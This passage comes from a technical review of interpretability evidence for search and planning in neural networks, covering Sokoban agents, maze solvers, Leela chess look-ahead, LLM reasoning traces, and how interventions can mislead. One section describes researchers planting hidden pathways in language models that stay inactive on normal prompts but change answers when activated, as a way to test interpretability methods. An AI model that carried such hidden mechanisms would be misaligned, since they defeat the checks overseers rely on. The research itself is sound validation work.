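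To see why the factor matters, suppose a path keeps 80% of its strength with each new square. This figure is invented, and the real network has many interacting kernels.

| Factor | Strength kept per square | After 15 squares | After 40 squares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 3.5% | 0.01% |
| 1.2 | 96% | 54% | 20% |
| 1.4 | 112% | Grows to its maximum | Stays at its maximum |

With a factor of 1.2, the path still fades, but much more slowly. This matches the finding that the edited network failed in the same way on much larger levels. With a factor of 1.4, the path doesn't fade at all, so the negative values from a wall may be too weak to remove a bad path. The paper's main text gives 1.4 as the factor that lets the agent hold longer paths, but its appendix reports that the network solved the 40-by-40 level with 1.2 and failed on it with 1.4. In that failure, the represented path got stuck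 in a loop, and activations elsewhere changed chaotically from step to step.

Strengthening some of the network's weights produced correct routes on boards it had never seen. This is good evidence that the network builds routes by repeating a local step, because there would be little reason to expect that result if it relied on rules that recognize whole layouts. Multiplying all the weights worked less well, which is a useful control.

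However, multiplying only the kernels of the path channels also worked less well, even though the explanation seems to single those out. The circuit predicted the direction of the effect but not the right factor. The evidence also comes from only two level designs, at various sizes, and there is no success rate over a large set of levels. A stronger test would use hundreds of large and ordinary levels and compare the edit with equal changes to other groups of kernels.

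The edit is weak evidence about how the network chooses between paths, since both a search and a race have to extend them. Another new edit is more relevant to that choice. It left two paths equally close to completion, and the agent then took the longer one.

### Mazes with loops

Research on mazes shows that success on larger sizes can be misleading. *Can You Learn an Algorithm?* (2021) found that recurrent networks trained on small mazes could solve many larger ones, and solved more when they ran for longer. In *End-to-end Algorithm Synthesis with Recurrent Networks* (2022), a network trained only on 9-by-9 mazes solved an 801-by-801 maze after 10,000 rounds of computation. Networks of this design also recovered when researchers replaced their activations midway with those from a different maze, still solving the original maze nearly every time.

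Such a network may not have learned a general method for finding paths, even if it solves large mazes. In *On Logical Extrapolation for Mazes with Recurrent and Implicit Networks*, Knutson, Chyba Rabeendran and colleagues (2024) tested the 2022 network on 100 mazes at each of several sizes up to 99 by 99, and it solved them all. They then changed two features of the training mazes, which had all started at a dead end and contained no loops. When the start could have several open neighbors, accuracy on 9-by-9 mazes fell from 100% to 72%. Loops also reduced accuracy sharply, and more computation didn't help.

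The network's errors on loops show that it had learned something close to dead-end filling. Its output matched that method's 98.8% of the time across 143,000 mazes, including cases where dead-end filling gives the wrong answer. A loop has no dead end to fill, so it stays in the output. The match isn't perfect, because the network has trouble when the start has several neighbors and dead-end filling doesn't.

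Loops matter here because they give a maze more than one route to compare. *Classical Energies Learn to Reason 1,000x Faster than Looped Models* (2026) explains that the right choice between two sides of a loop depends on their distances to the goal. The paper's small model, which fills dead ends, solved none of the test mazes with loops at first. After the researchers added a layer that could store distances, it solved 99.9% of them.

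Knutson and colleagues also trained new networks on 9-by-9 mazes that included some loops. Even a few loops greatly improved overall accuracy, but the networks became worse at extrapolating to larger mazes. Success on one kind of new situation therefore didn't predict success on another.

Later networks have overcome some of these limits. Etcheverry, Miotti and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning with Neural Cellular Automata*, used a network in which each square receives information only from its immediate neighbors. After training on 9-by-9 mazes, it solved 100% of 201-by-201 mazes, compared with 74.0% for the 2022 design. It had 13,000 rounds of computation to the 2022 design's 2,000, although each round of the 2022 design involved far more computation. Activity in the newer network spread along many paths at once and then retreated from the dead ends.

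A version trained on 30-by-30 mazes with loops did something closer to improving a plan. In one maze, it settled on a valid route, then found a shorter one and switched to it. *2D Spatial Reasoning with Adaptive Neural Cellular Automata* (2026) tested a similar network on 1,000 mazes of the same size from a generator not used in training. The network found a valid path in all of them and a shortest path in 99.4%. Local rules can therefore handle long distances, new layouts and multiple routes, at least in mazes.

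### What a size limit shows

Failure on larger mazes is weak evidence against search, because a search with a fixed number of steps and a local rule whose signal fades with distance will both fail when the solution is too long. The way the network fails is more informative. If a search ran out of steps, allowing more steps should help, and mazes with more junctions should need more. If a signal faded, failure should depend mostly on the length of the route, and extra steps should make little difference.

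The Sokoban agent seems to fail on zig-zag levels because its representation of a long path fades. These levels offer few real choices of route, and strengthening the network's connections helped, while extra thinking steps didn't. The failures show that the network can only hold paths up to a certain length, but they provide almost no evidence about how it would choose between two paths.

Limits on a model's output can also cause failures. *Video Models Reason Early* (2026) studies models that solve mazes by generating a video of something moving through them. Success drops sharply when the route is longer than 10 to 12 steps, partly because the video is too short to show the whole solution. The paper attributes the failures to difficulty carrying out long plans, not selecting them.

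### A new edit for chess

Jenner et al. and Cruz corrupted or removed information about future moves in the Leela network. A new kind of edit, which they did not try, would leave this information intact but send it to the wrong move.

Suppose line A wins a rook and line B wins a pawn, and an attention head such as L12H12 links the end of each line to its first move. Researchers would swap the links, so that A's first move receives information from the end of line B and vice versa. They would then read the raw scores of the two first moves.

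Suppose the head normally adds 2 to A's score and 0.5 to B's. If it carries a general measure of how well a line ends, which a search could use to compare outcomes, the swap should lower A's score by 1.5 and raise B's by 1.5. If it carries details that only the rule for a particular tactic can use, the swapped information will be useless for scoring either move, and both scores should fall, by up to 2 for A and 0.5 for B. Linking the first moves to random squares would show how much damage comes from breaking the original links alone.

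A rise in B's score would be hard to explain with separate rules for each tactic. Heuristics could still explain it if they all shared a scale for how good an outcome is, but such a scale is a large part of what evaluation requires. A fall in both scores would be less conclusive, because a search might label each outcome with the line it belongs to.

### A new edit for language models

Most edits to rhyming models change a word or its sound. Researchers could instead change the model's representation of how much room is left in the line, by activating Hanna and Ameisen's "near the end of a line" features early. This makes most of the Qwen3 models rhyme too soon. Researchers could also test whether it changes which word a model prefers.

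The test needs a model that has similar features and at least two candidate words active at the line break. The more strongly active word should need a long lead-up, and the other should fit a very short line, as "habit" does in "Force of habit". Researchers would activate the near-the-end features at the line break and compare the candidates before the model writes the next line.

If the model searches by working out how each line would end, it should switch to the word that suits a short line. If heuristics score the words only on rhyme and topic, the model should keep the higher-scoring word and write a line that makes less sense. Neither account predicts a switch when both words suit a short line, so such pairs can serve as a control.

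A defender of heuristics could add a rule that favors words from short phrases whenever a line is about to end. That rule would favor "habit" whatever the first line was about. Researchers could test for this with two first lines that have the same rhyme, where "Force of habit" makes sense after only one of them. A search should switch to "habit" only after that line, while the added rule should favor it after both.

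## Cases where look-ahead finds the answer but does not decide the output

Jenner and colleagues ran their look-ahead tests only on puzzles that Leela solves, so they left out any case where the network looked ahead, found the winning move and then played something else. Sandmann and colleagues looked for such cases. They use the term *forgotten puzzle* for a puzzle where the winning move ranks first partway through the network but not at the end.

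### Reading a move at every layer

After Leela's last layer, an output step turns the activations into move probabilities. Sandmann and colleagues worked out which move that step would favor if the network stopped early. To read layer 6, for example, they zeroed everything later layers would add, kept those layers' rescaling, and passed the result to the output step. Researchers who study language models call this technique the *logit lens*.

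Training fitted the output step only to the last layer, so the early readings could have been meaningless. To check, the researchers used each layer's readings to play chess against the others. The rating rose from 609 at layer 0 to 1,117 at layer 11, 1,670 at layer 13 and 2,268 for the full network, whose layers are numbered from 0 to 14. The readings therefore contain some chess skill, though most of the improvement comes in the last three layers.

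In one forgotten puzzle, Black can force checkmate by capturing on f1 with the queen. The table gives the probability of this move and five others at various depths.

| Black's move | Layer 0 | Layer 11 | Layer 12 | Layer 13 | Final output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queen takes f1 (wins) | 45.7% | 60.3% | 88.3% | 30.6% | 5.8% |
| Queen takes h2 | 23.8% | 23.3% | 3.3% | 3.1% | 0.2% |
| Queen takes g3 | 15.0% | 6.3% | 2.3% | 11.0% | 0.2% |
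| Queen takes h4 | 13.4% | 0.2% | 0.3% | 2.0% | 0.3% |
| Queen to c8 | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 2.4% | 37.0% |
| Queen to d7 | 0.0% | 0.6% | 0.3% | 7.4% | 24.7% |

At layer 12, the winning capture rises to 88% and the other captures almost disappear. This layer contains L12H12, the attention head that links the third move's square to the first's. At layer 14, Leela instead favors a quiet queen move to c8, after which Black is losing.

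### Look-ahead in 8,648 forgotten puzzles

To find more of these puzzles, Sandmann and colleagues used filters similar to those of Jenner and colleagues. They also required Leela to assign more than 50% probability to each of the player's later moves when the game reached that move. A network that meets this condition can finish the combination, although it may not have found the finish from the starting position. They found 8,648 forgotten puzzles, compared with 23,601 that Leela solves under the same filters.

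They then repeated the look-ahead tests on the forgotten puzzles:

- **Patching.** Corrupting the squares of the third and later moves again had an unusually large effect on the winning move's log odds. The researchers counted look-ahead as present if patching the third move's square did more damage than 95% of patches to random squares. It was present in 85.9% of the 5,597 puzzles they could test.
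- **Cutting a link.** Setting L12H12's weight from the third move's square to the first's to zero lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. In 61.6% of puzzles, this did more than removing the head's other 4,095 weights together.
- **Probing.** A probe found the third move in up to 79% of forgotten puzzles, compared with 90% of solved ones.

The same kind of information about future moves is therefore present in most forgotten puzzles and still raises the winning move's score. The difference is how much other influences lower that score.

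Each layer has an attention step followed by a feed-forward step, which processes each square separately. The last layer's feed-forward step contributes most to the override. Because it comes after all the attention steps, it can only use information already stored at each square.

It doesn't account for every forgotten puzzle. The winning move still ranked first at layer 13 in only 43.7% of them; in the rest, another move had already overtaken it. The last layer then lowered the winning move's median probability further, from 26.2% to 15.9%.

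Sandmann and colleagues also found correct moves that rank first and later lose that rank in all six Leela networks they examined, but they ran the causal tests on only one network. *Beyond Search-Imitation* (2026), which fine-tunes a larger Leela network, treats the results as applying to this type of network rather than to one set of weights.

### Steering against safe play

The moves that replace the winning ones tend to be safe. In 98.3% of forgotten puzzles, the solution starts with a capture, check or sacrifice, and in 68.3% Leela plays a quiet move instead. Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the last layers apply a general preference for safety, which usually helps but leads to the wrong move in these positions.

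They measured this preference with the evaluation terms of Stockfish 8, an older chess engine whose formulas people can read. If *c* is a term such as king safety and layer ℓ gives move *m* the probability π(*m*), the layer's preference for *c* is

Σ π(*m*) × (*c* after *m* − *c* before *m*)

Suppose a layer assigns 60% probability to a sacrifice that costs 50 points of king safety and 40% to a quiet move that adds 20. Its preference for king safety is then 0.6 × (−50) + 0.4 × 20 = −22. If a later layer swaps the two probabilities, the preference rises to −8. On 10,000 positions from ordinary engine games, the last layers shifted toward protecting the player's own king and reducing the opponent's threats.

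To test whether this shift causes the forgetting, the researchers found the direction *v* in the activations that most increases the full network's preference for a term. They then changed the activations *h* at every square to

*h*′ = *h* + α × (average length of *h*) × *v*

where *v* has length 1 and a negative α steers against the preference. The best setting made Leela care less about the opponent's threats, at layer 13 with α = −0.5. They chose this setting using 10,000 general puzzles and tried it on 8,595 forgotten puzzles that were not among them. Leela now solved 71.7%.

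On the general puzzles, the edit raised the share solved from 88.6% to 92.5%. Leela solved 519 puzzles it had previously failed and failed 129 it had previously solved, so the preference for safety had been useful in some positions. As a control, the researchers steered the network along 50 random directions on the same puzzles, choosing the strength in the same way. These did much worse, so the improvement depended on the direction of the edit.

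Random directions can't rule out the possibility that an edit just favors captures and checks, which would also solve more puzzles because nearly all the solutions start with forcing moves. The researchers tested this by measuring how well each Stockfish term distinguishes captures, checks, sacrifices and quiet moves. Terms that distinguish them better tended to work better for steering, with a correlation of 0.45 for recovering forgotten puzzles. But three of the four safety terms worked better than this relationship predicts, and the term for the opponent's threats exceeded the prediction by the most.

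Steering also solved 34.4% of the general puzzles that no layer had solved. These had no earlier solution to recover, so the edit must do more than remove an override. It probably makes Leela more aggressive in general, which helps in a puzzle set where aggression usually wins. The 71.7% is good evidence that a preference for safety contributes to forgetting, but some of those puzzles may have been recovered more because of the added aggression than because of the earlier look-ahead.

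Steering at layer 2 to put more weight on the weakness of the opponent's king recovered 240 forgotten puzzles. The winning move's probability changed little through the middle layers, and about three quarters of the gain in log odds came in the last layer. The early edit therefore worked mainly by weakening the last layer's override, and there is little sign that it led the middle layers to a better solution.

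### What the training target favored

Leela's training rewards agreement with a search, but correct imitation of that search rarely explains why the last layer preferred the safe move in forgotten puzzles. Sandmann and colleagues ran the training procedure's search, with its original settings, on every forgotten puzzle. On average, it spent 93.1% of its visits on the winning move, which was the most visited move in 99.4% of puzzles. The training target would therefore nearly always have favored the solution if these positions had come up in training. By the training procedure's measure of error, layer 13 was closer to the target than the final output was in 77.5% of forgotten puzzles.

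The last layer helps on the puzzles that Leela solves, since layer 13 alone finds only 76.7% of those solutions. A network that learned to give slightly too much weight to safe moves could therefore do well on average in training and still fail in unusual positions like those in the forgotten puzzles. When the full engine could search 128 positions, it solved 92.0% of the forgotten puzzles.

### Was the early preference a heuristic?

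A correct move can rank first at an early layer for a bad reason. In the example, the reading at layer 0 gives 98% of the probability to four queen captures, three of which lose. The winning capture ranks first before the network has done much of the computation that could find a checkmate. In the forum post *When does a chess transformer see a knight fork*, Litman reports a similar pattern in Maia-3, where a fork's score usually jumped in the sixth of eight layers but in some positions was already high in the second. Litman suspects that the early layers were responding to how well defended the landing square was.

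The definition of a forgotten puzzle includes such cases, since a lead at any earlier layer is enough. Sandmann and colleagues therefore tested whether the lead depends on look-ahead. They took 2,068 puzzles in which patching had detected look-ahead and the winning move still ranked first at layer 13. Cutting the L12H12 link displaced the move from first place in 29.9% of them, compared with 5.8% when they cut the head's strongest other link. When they also cut the same link in L13H3, a head in the next layer, the figure rose to 44.4%, compared with 7.5% for the control.

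These figures are minimums, because the information could also travel by other routes, but they cover a small part of the dataset. Cutting both links removed the winning move from the top in 32.2% of the 3,781 puzzles where it led at layer 13, compared with 8.4% for the control cuts. The 32.2% is about 1,220 puzzles, or 14% of the 8,648. Where the move stayed on top after both links were cut, a heuristic could have put it there, with look-ahead only adding support. Even where the links matter, they could carry information from a detector for a familiar mating pattern, as in the puzzles that Leela solves.

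Another version of the objection uses Leela's value output, its forecast of the game's result. The forum post *Evidence against learned search in a chess-playing neural network* tested Leela on 1,895 composed chess problems with a single winning move. Leela chose the right first move in just over half of them, but its forecast chance of winning was only about 40% in those problems, compared with 30% in the ones it got wrong. A player who had seen a forced mate would be almost certain of winning. The post concludes that Leela mostly recognizes patterns that span several moves.

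A researcher on the look-ahead paper replied that a network may favor many of these first moves without computing why they win. The paper had used a weaker network to screen out puzzles with such moves. Sandmann and colleagues used similar screening, and their results partly support this reply. Leela's average estimated chance of winning was 63.0% in solved puzzles and 21.6% in forgotten ones, a much wider gap than 40% to 30%.

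The 21.6% forecast does not show that look-ahead failed in the forgotten puzzles. The value output learns to predict the results of games played the way Leela plays, so it should be low if Leela is likely to choose the wrong move. Sandmann and colleagues averaged the forecasts for the positions after each legal move, weighted by the probability of that move, and got 23.0%, close to the direct forecast.

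### Influence without control

A wrong move is therefore weak evidence that a network didn't look ahead. Tests that only count solved puzzles will miss cases where look-ahead finds the right move but another influence determines the output.

Finding a look-ahead circuit is also weak evidence about what the network will do. In the puzzle with the capture on f1, cutting the L12H12 link lowers the winning move's probability from 5.8% to 1.0%. Its log odds fall by 1.79, nearly as much as the average drop of 1.88 that Jenner and colleagues got from their best patch. Log odds alone would show a strong effect here, but Leela doesn't play the winning move with or without the link. To test for counterfactual match, researchers also need to report how often an edit changes the chosen move.

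The forgotten puzzles also give some evidence on whether Leela compares outcomes. When Sandmann and colleagues gave the network the positions that follow its possible moves, its value output was highest for the position after the winning move in 97.0% of forgotten puzzles. A program that tried each move and picked the one with the highest value would therefore solve nearly all of them. Leela evidently doesn't choose its move this way in a single pass on these puzzles. It could still be comparing outcomes by some other internal measure that gives safety too much weight, which would be compatible with the steering results.

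### Search that language models write down

Language models can write out a search before they answer, and that search may also have little effect on the answer. Whether their activations contain a search is a separate question.

In *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) had 27 models play four-in-a-row against each other. Players take turns placing pieces anywhere on a board of four rows and nine columns, and the first to get four in a line wins. Fourteen of the models, including versions of DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi, make their full reasoning available. The researchers used GPT-5 to turn 9,696 reasoning traces from these models into trees of the moves and replies that the model had considered. In a sample of 140, the trees closely matched the ones a person drew up.

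They then compared several formulas for predicting the chosen move from the tree. All of them score a board by its patterns, such as three in a row. A *myopic* formula scores the board right after each candidate move and does not use the rest of the tree. A *full-tree* formula scores the final board of each written line and works backward, assuming that each side picks its best option.

Suppose move A leads to a board worth 5, but the trace includes a reply that lowers it to −3. Move B leads to a board worth 3, and the worst reply in the trace lowers it to 2. The myopic formula favors A and the full-tree formula favors B. A third formula mixes the two scores, with a weight γ on the deeper one:

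- A: (1 − γ) × 5 + γ × (−3) = 5 − 8γ
- B: (1 − γ) × 3 + γ × 2 = 3 − γ

B comes out ahead once γ is above 2/7, or about 0.29. The γ fitted to the models' actual moves was close to zero for all 13 models with enough data. The myopic formula also predicted every model's moves better than the full-tree formula did. With a broader set of board patterns, γ was zero for ten models and between 0.21 and 0.44 for the other three, so a few models may make some use of the deeper lines.

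Chen and colleagues also removed paragraphs from the traces of three models, gave each model its shortened trace, and had it choose a move again almost immediately. The table shows how often each model's move changed.

| What the researchers removed | Move changed |
|---|---|
| The final decision | 0.0% to 2.1% |
| The final decision and all discussion of the chosen move | 32.0%, 38.8% and 60.2% |
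| The final decision and the longest discussion of another move | 1.2%, 0.0% and 0.4% |
| As in the second row, but with paragraphs that mention only the model's own first moves put back | 4.1%, 2.5% and 4.5% |

The written reasoning matters, since removing the discussion of the chosen move often changed the choice. Putting back the shallow paragraphs almost completely restored the original move, and adding paragraphs about the opponent's replies made little further difference.

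However, a paragraph that mentions only the first move may contain a verdict, such as "this move wins", that the model reached by looking further ahead. Deleting the deeper analysis would then leave its conclusion in the trace. The edits show that the model doesn't need the deep lines once it has the rest of the trace, but those lines could have influenced the verdict when the model first wrote it. The fitted formulas are better evidence that the deeper lines have little effect on the models' choices, because the formulas use the original choices and don't depend on which paragraphs the researchers removed.

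## How interventions can mislead

In the forgotten chess puzzles, Leela looked ahead but other influences decided its move, so someone judging by the move alone could miss the lookahead. Researchers can also make the opposite mistake of crediting a network with a plan it doesn't ordinarily use, because an edit can still change the network's behavior just as the plan hypothesis predicts. Removing part of a network can mislead too, because the rest may compensate and hide the part's importance.

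### Activations outside their normal range

Suppose a probe's reading for "push right" stays between 0 and 9 in ordinary play. A later neuron favors pushing right, with a strength of

max(0, reading − 10)

In ordinary play the neuron's strength is always 0, so it has no influence. If researchers raise the reading to 30, the strength becomes 20 and the agent pushes right, as if it had followed an edited plan. A random vector of the same size would hardly change the reading, so the edit would probably pass a random control too.

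*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) shows that several common kinds of edit push activations away from their natural distribution, even when the edits have the intended effect on behavior. This shift is harmless if later layers ignore it, but harmful if the unusual values activate a pathway that the network does not normally use. To catch such cases, the software library *reward-lens* (2026) measures how far the edited activations lie from normal ones. It treats an edit as suspicious if this distance and the edit's effect are both large.

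Distance from a model's normal activity is an unreliable warning that an edit is misleading. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) planted hidden pathways in four language models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters. The pathways are inactive on every test prompt, but an edit can activate them and change the model's answer, for example from "he" to "she". By switching the pathways off, the researchers could tell which successful edits depended on them. They then measured how often a warning score was higher for one of these edits than for one that would have succeeded anyway. Guessing would give 50%. On the pronoun task, two standard distance measures scored 21% to 46%, so the edits that depended on a planted pathway tended to look more normal than the others.

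Their own test restricts each neuron after the edit to the range it has in ordinary runs with the same answer, then measures how much of the model's preference for that answer disappears. In the example above, this would hold the neuron at 0 and remove the push to the right. The test scored 82% to 100% when the pathway drove individual neurons outside their normal range. When every neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was unusual, it scored 39% to 70% in the three larger models. Comparing combinations of activations with normal ones helped in some models but not all.

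In models without planted pathways, at most 0.8% of successful standard edits relied on neurons outside their normal range. This is reassuring, but the test would have missed nearly all unusual combinations of neuron values. For the Sokoban agent, researchers could check how often the probe's reading reaches 30 without any edits, since 30 was the target used on hard levels. They could also repeat the edit at lower strengths to see whether the agent still follows it.

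### Dormant pathways

An edit can also activate an unused pathway by changing a combination of activations that look relevant for different reasons. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) illustrate this in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* with a network that copies its input *x* to its output. Its middle layer holds the numbers *x*, 0 and *x*, and the output is twice the second number plus the third. The first number varies with the input but has no effect on the output, while the second could affect the output but is always 0.

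Patching can be limited to one *direction*, a particular weighted combination of activations. If **v** is a direction of length 1, the patched activations are

*h*′ = *h* + (**v**·*h*ₛ − **v**·*h*) × **v**

where *h*ₛ comes from the run on the other input. The table shows what happens when the input is 1 and the patch comes from a run on 5.

| Run | First number | Second number | Third number | Output |
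|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input 1, no patch | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Input 5, no patch | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Input 1, third number patched | 1 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Input 1, patched along an equal mix of the first two | 3 | 2 | 1 | 5 |

Both patches produce the output for 5, so both achieve counterfactual match. But the last patch works by taking a difference in the first number, which the network ignores, and writing part of that difference into the second number, which the network normally leaves at 0.

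Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2, an early language model. They gave it unfinished sentences about two people. In one, Mary and John go to a store, John gives someone a bottle of milk, and the model has to supply the name "Mary". They used *distributed alignment search* (DAS), which fits a direction so that patching along it has a desired effect. The effect they wanted was for the model to act as if the names had appeared in the other order. They applied DAS to a feed-forward layer that earlier work had found to contribute little to this task.

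Patching along the fitted direction reduced the model's preference for the right name by 46.7% on average. Removing the part of the direction that the layer's output weights ignore lowered that figure to 13.5%. Replacing all the layer's activations slightly strengthened the preference. Fitting could produce an effective direction even after the layer's weights were replaced with random numbers.

They also applied DAS to the running total to which every layer adds its output. The same patch there reversed the model's preference on average, and removing the part that doesn't affect the relevant attention heads made little difference. They therefore recommend editing at places like this, which later layers can't bypass.

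### The reply to Makelov

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, dispute both the test and the word "illusion". In the copying network, the third number is the genuine route from input to output. But removing the part of its direction that the output weights ignore changes the patched output from 5 to 1.8, so the test would reject the genuine route too.

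Wu and colleagues also point out that the GPT-2 patch changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, which they consider a failure to find any structure. Makelov and colleagues had argued that a partial shift still matters, because several components often contribute to the same answer. In another experiment, Makelov and colleagues had fitted each direction to a single pair of facts. Wu and colleagues object that such a direction may just make the model give the other answer. They recommend fitting each direction on many examples and testing it on different ones.

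Wu and colleagues see these effects as facts about how networks represent information. Atticus Geiger is an author of both their reply and the conference version of the original paper (Makelov, Lange and colleagues, 2024), so the two sides overlap.

The reply shows that a direction isn't discredited just because part of it is ignored. The success with random weights is harder to dismiss, because the original layer can't have learned a variable that appears just as easily when the layer is untrained. This may not matter to researchers who only want to control a model. But a claim that the network searches is about how it normally works, so an edit that creates a new route to the answer is poor evidence for that claim.

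Liu and Chen's experiments show why fitted edits need particular care. When they trained DAS with visible pathways present, 81% to 100% of its successes on the pronoun task came mainly through those pathways. In GPT-2, penalizing unusual later activations cut this share from nearly all to under 5%. They also kept DAS away from the most obvious directions in an unmodified 6.9-billion-parameter model. When they excluded only one main component, DAS still succeeded 2,232 times without any sign of such a pathway. The genuine signal was probably spread over several directions. Fitted edits can therefore easily exploit dormant pathways when they exist, but it is unclear how often they exist naturally.

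This risk is lower for the Sokoban probes because researchers trained them to predict moves rather than change them. But a probe's vector can still point partly along a dormant direction, and steering with that vector would then activate the direction. Direct edits to the path channels, together with the kernels that read those channels, are better evidence that the agent normally uses its stored routes.

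### Other components can compensate for a removal

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues found in *The Hydra Effect* (2023) that when they removed one attention layer from a language model, another layer compensated. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) reports the same effect in many later layers of different models, though its size varies between attention heads.

Removing attention heads can make them look unimportant if other heads compensate, as happens when GPT-2 must choose between two names. Three heads copy the right name to the output, and the model normally prefers that name by a margin of 2.57. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that removing all three changes the margin by only 0.28, because eight other heads make up for the loss. Removing the main heads and these backups together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual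 effects.

Gong and colleagues find such backups by removing each remaining component twice, once from the intact model and once after removing the main heads. Removing a backup has a much larger effect the second time. As a control, they removed other sets of three heads at similar depths whose removal did similar damage, and this did not reveal the known backups. They also froze the suspected backups at their normal outputs to keep them from responding to the removal, and the margin dropped sharply.

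Compensation doesn't always involve a backup that switches on. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that some components constantly oppose a signal, so their opposition disappears when the signal does. They varied the strength λ of a signal about whether a statement is true, where 1 is normal, 0 is no signal and −1 is the signal for the opposite answer. Within this range, a later component's contribution was close to a straight line:

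contribution = *c* + γλ

Here *c* doesn't depend on the signal, and a negative γ means the component opposes the signal. Of the 81 components tested, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of these opposed the signal.

Suppose a plan adds 10λ to a move's score, where λ is the plan's strength (normally 1), and a later component adds −4λ. The score is normally 10 − 4 = 6. Removing the plan lowers it to 0, a drop of 6, although the plan itself contributes 10. At half strength, the score is 5 − 2 = 3. A backup that responds only to a complete loss of the plan would contribute nothing at half strength, so tests at intermediate strengths can distinguish it from a component whose effect scales with the plan.

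Both forms of compensation seem to occur in GPT-2. *Copy Suppression* (2023) attributes 39% of the compensation in the names task to two heads that normally work against the right answer. Other heads have no large opposing effect at first but start to help after the removal.

A small effect from cutting one link in Leela is weak evidence against look-ahead, since other heads may compensate. Cutting a second link as well, as Sandmann and colleagues did in the forgotten puzzles, helps address this problem. But to identify a backup, researchers would also need to know whether cutting the second link has a larger effect once the first is cut.

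Compensation can resemble planning. If a Sokoban agent still solves a level after researchers erase the route from its memory, it may have worked the route out again or kept a copy elsewhere in memory. A copy could restore the route at once, while working it out again should take several stages of computation.

### Several algorithms in the same network

Even when edits stay in the normal range and nothing compensates, different algorithms can pass the same tests. Researchers call an explanation *identifiable* if the evidence and assumptions allow only one. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, studied networks small enough to check a huge number of possible explanations. One had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. There are several ways to do this:

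- (A or B) and not (A and B)
- (A and not B) or (B and not A)

The researchers first looked for parts of the network that could compute XOR by themselves. They found 85, and on average each had 536 consistent interpretations as a set of logic gates. They then started with two candidate algorithms and used interchange interventions to look for them in the network. They found 159 perfect mappings from an algorithm to the network, including some for each algorithm.

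The maze had a small version of this problem, since the searcher and the heavy-penalty rules made the same choice after every edit in the table. In the XOR network, each algorithm correctly predicts the effects of swapping its own variables, so more swaps of the same kind won't distinguish between them.

Larger networks had more possible explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of perfect mappings rose from 8 to 3,700. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, at least up to four gates, perhaps because the network had less spare capacity. These networks are tiny, and Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that the problem might not carry over to large language models, but they think anyone who expects it to disappear should explain why.

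They also ask whether an explanation needs to be unique. If researchers only want to predict or control a network, several explanations may serve equally well. If they want to know whether it searches, uniqueness matters only for some differences between explanations. Two explanations that place a comparison of routes in different layers both imply that the network searches. But if one describes a comparison of routes and the other a set of additive rules, the question remains open.

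### When the mapping does the planning

A flexible mapping makes this problem much worse. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove the theorem mentioned earlier, that an unrestricted mapping can align any algorithm with any network. The proof covers interventions that copy values from runs on other inputs, and it rests on five assumptions:

1. The possible inputs can be listed, even if the list never ends. This is true of text.
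2. Different inputs always produce different activations, in every layer.
3. In every layer, some set of activations can produce each possible output.
4. The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to match the steps of the algorithm.
5. The network gives the right answers on the task, as the algorithm does.

Under the second assumption, the activations determine the exact input, so a mapping can use them to compute what the algorithm would do. The third assumption ensures that the mapping can find activations that produce that answer. Sutter and colleagues acknowledge that both assumptions can fail in some networks.

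Suppose an agent at the fork in the maze goes left when it sees a green sign and right when it sees a red one. In every maze it meets, the green sign appears when the left route is better. The agent only reacts to the sign, but its activations may still contain the lengths of both routes. A researcher could use a flexible mapping to calculate from those lengths that left is worth 7 and right is worth 5, and label these numbers as the agent's own evaluations.

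Researchers now use the mapping to raise the right route's value to 8. The mapping writes in the activations from a maze with a red sign, and the agent goes right. The search hypothesis predicted this, but the comparison took place in the mapping, not in the agent. If researchers changed only the activations for the right route's length, the agent would still see a green sign and go left.

Sutter and colleagues show that this can happen in practice. They used a flexible mapping to align an algorithm for the names task with language models whose weights were still random. In 100% of cases, the edited models gave the answer the algorithm predicted, although the models could not do the task. When the researchers allowed only linear mappings, the match followed the model's progress during training much more closely.

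The theorem shows that a perfect mapping exists, but not that researchers can learn it from limited data or that it will work on new inputs. When Sutter and colleagues tested a mapping on names that were not in its training data, it failed. This supports Geiger, Harding and Icard's view that a good explanation should predict what a system does in new circumstances. But some flexible mappings did work on new examples of a familiar kind, so the test cases have to differ enough from the training data to expose memorization.

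### Which safeguards catch which errors

Researchers can best guard against a mapping that does the planning itself by choosing a simple one and fixing it before they measure its effects. The Sokoban probes, for example, are too small to work out a route. Simplicity alone is not enough, because the misleading direction in GPT-2 was also simple. It was found by searching for an effective edit, not fixed in advance. A simple mapping may also miss a plan that the network stores in a complicated way.

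Testing on held-out edits exposes memorized answers but is much less useful for detecting dormant pathways. Makelov and colleagues tested their GPT-2 direction with new names, objects and sentence templates, and it still had its effect. Held-out edits should therefore be of a different kind from the edits used to find the representation. For example, if researchers found a representation in a chess model by editing the player's own moves, they should test it by editing the opponent's reply.

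Adding random vectors of the same size as a fitted edit can show that a network is fragile, but it does little to reveal whether the edit works through a particular pathway the network doesn't normally use. A fairer control is to run the same fitting procedure on an untrained network. If it works equally well there, its success in the trained network is poor evidence that training produced a plan.

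Rival algorithms should include very simple ones, because an edit that appears to transfer a plan may have transferred only the next action. To check this in Sokoban, researchers could copy a route from a run where the agent's next step is the same but its later steps differ. The agent's later steps in the edited run should change if the edit transfers the route, but not if it transfers only the next action.

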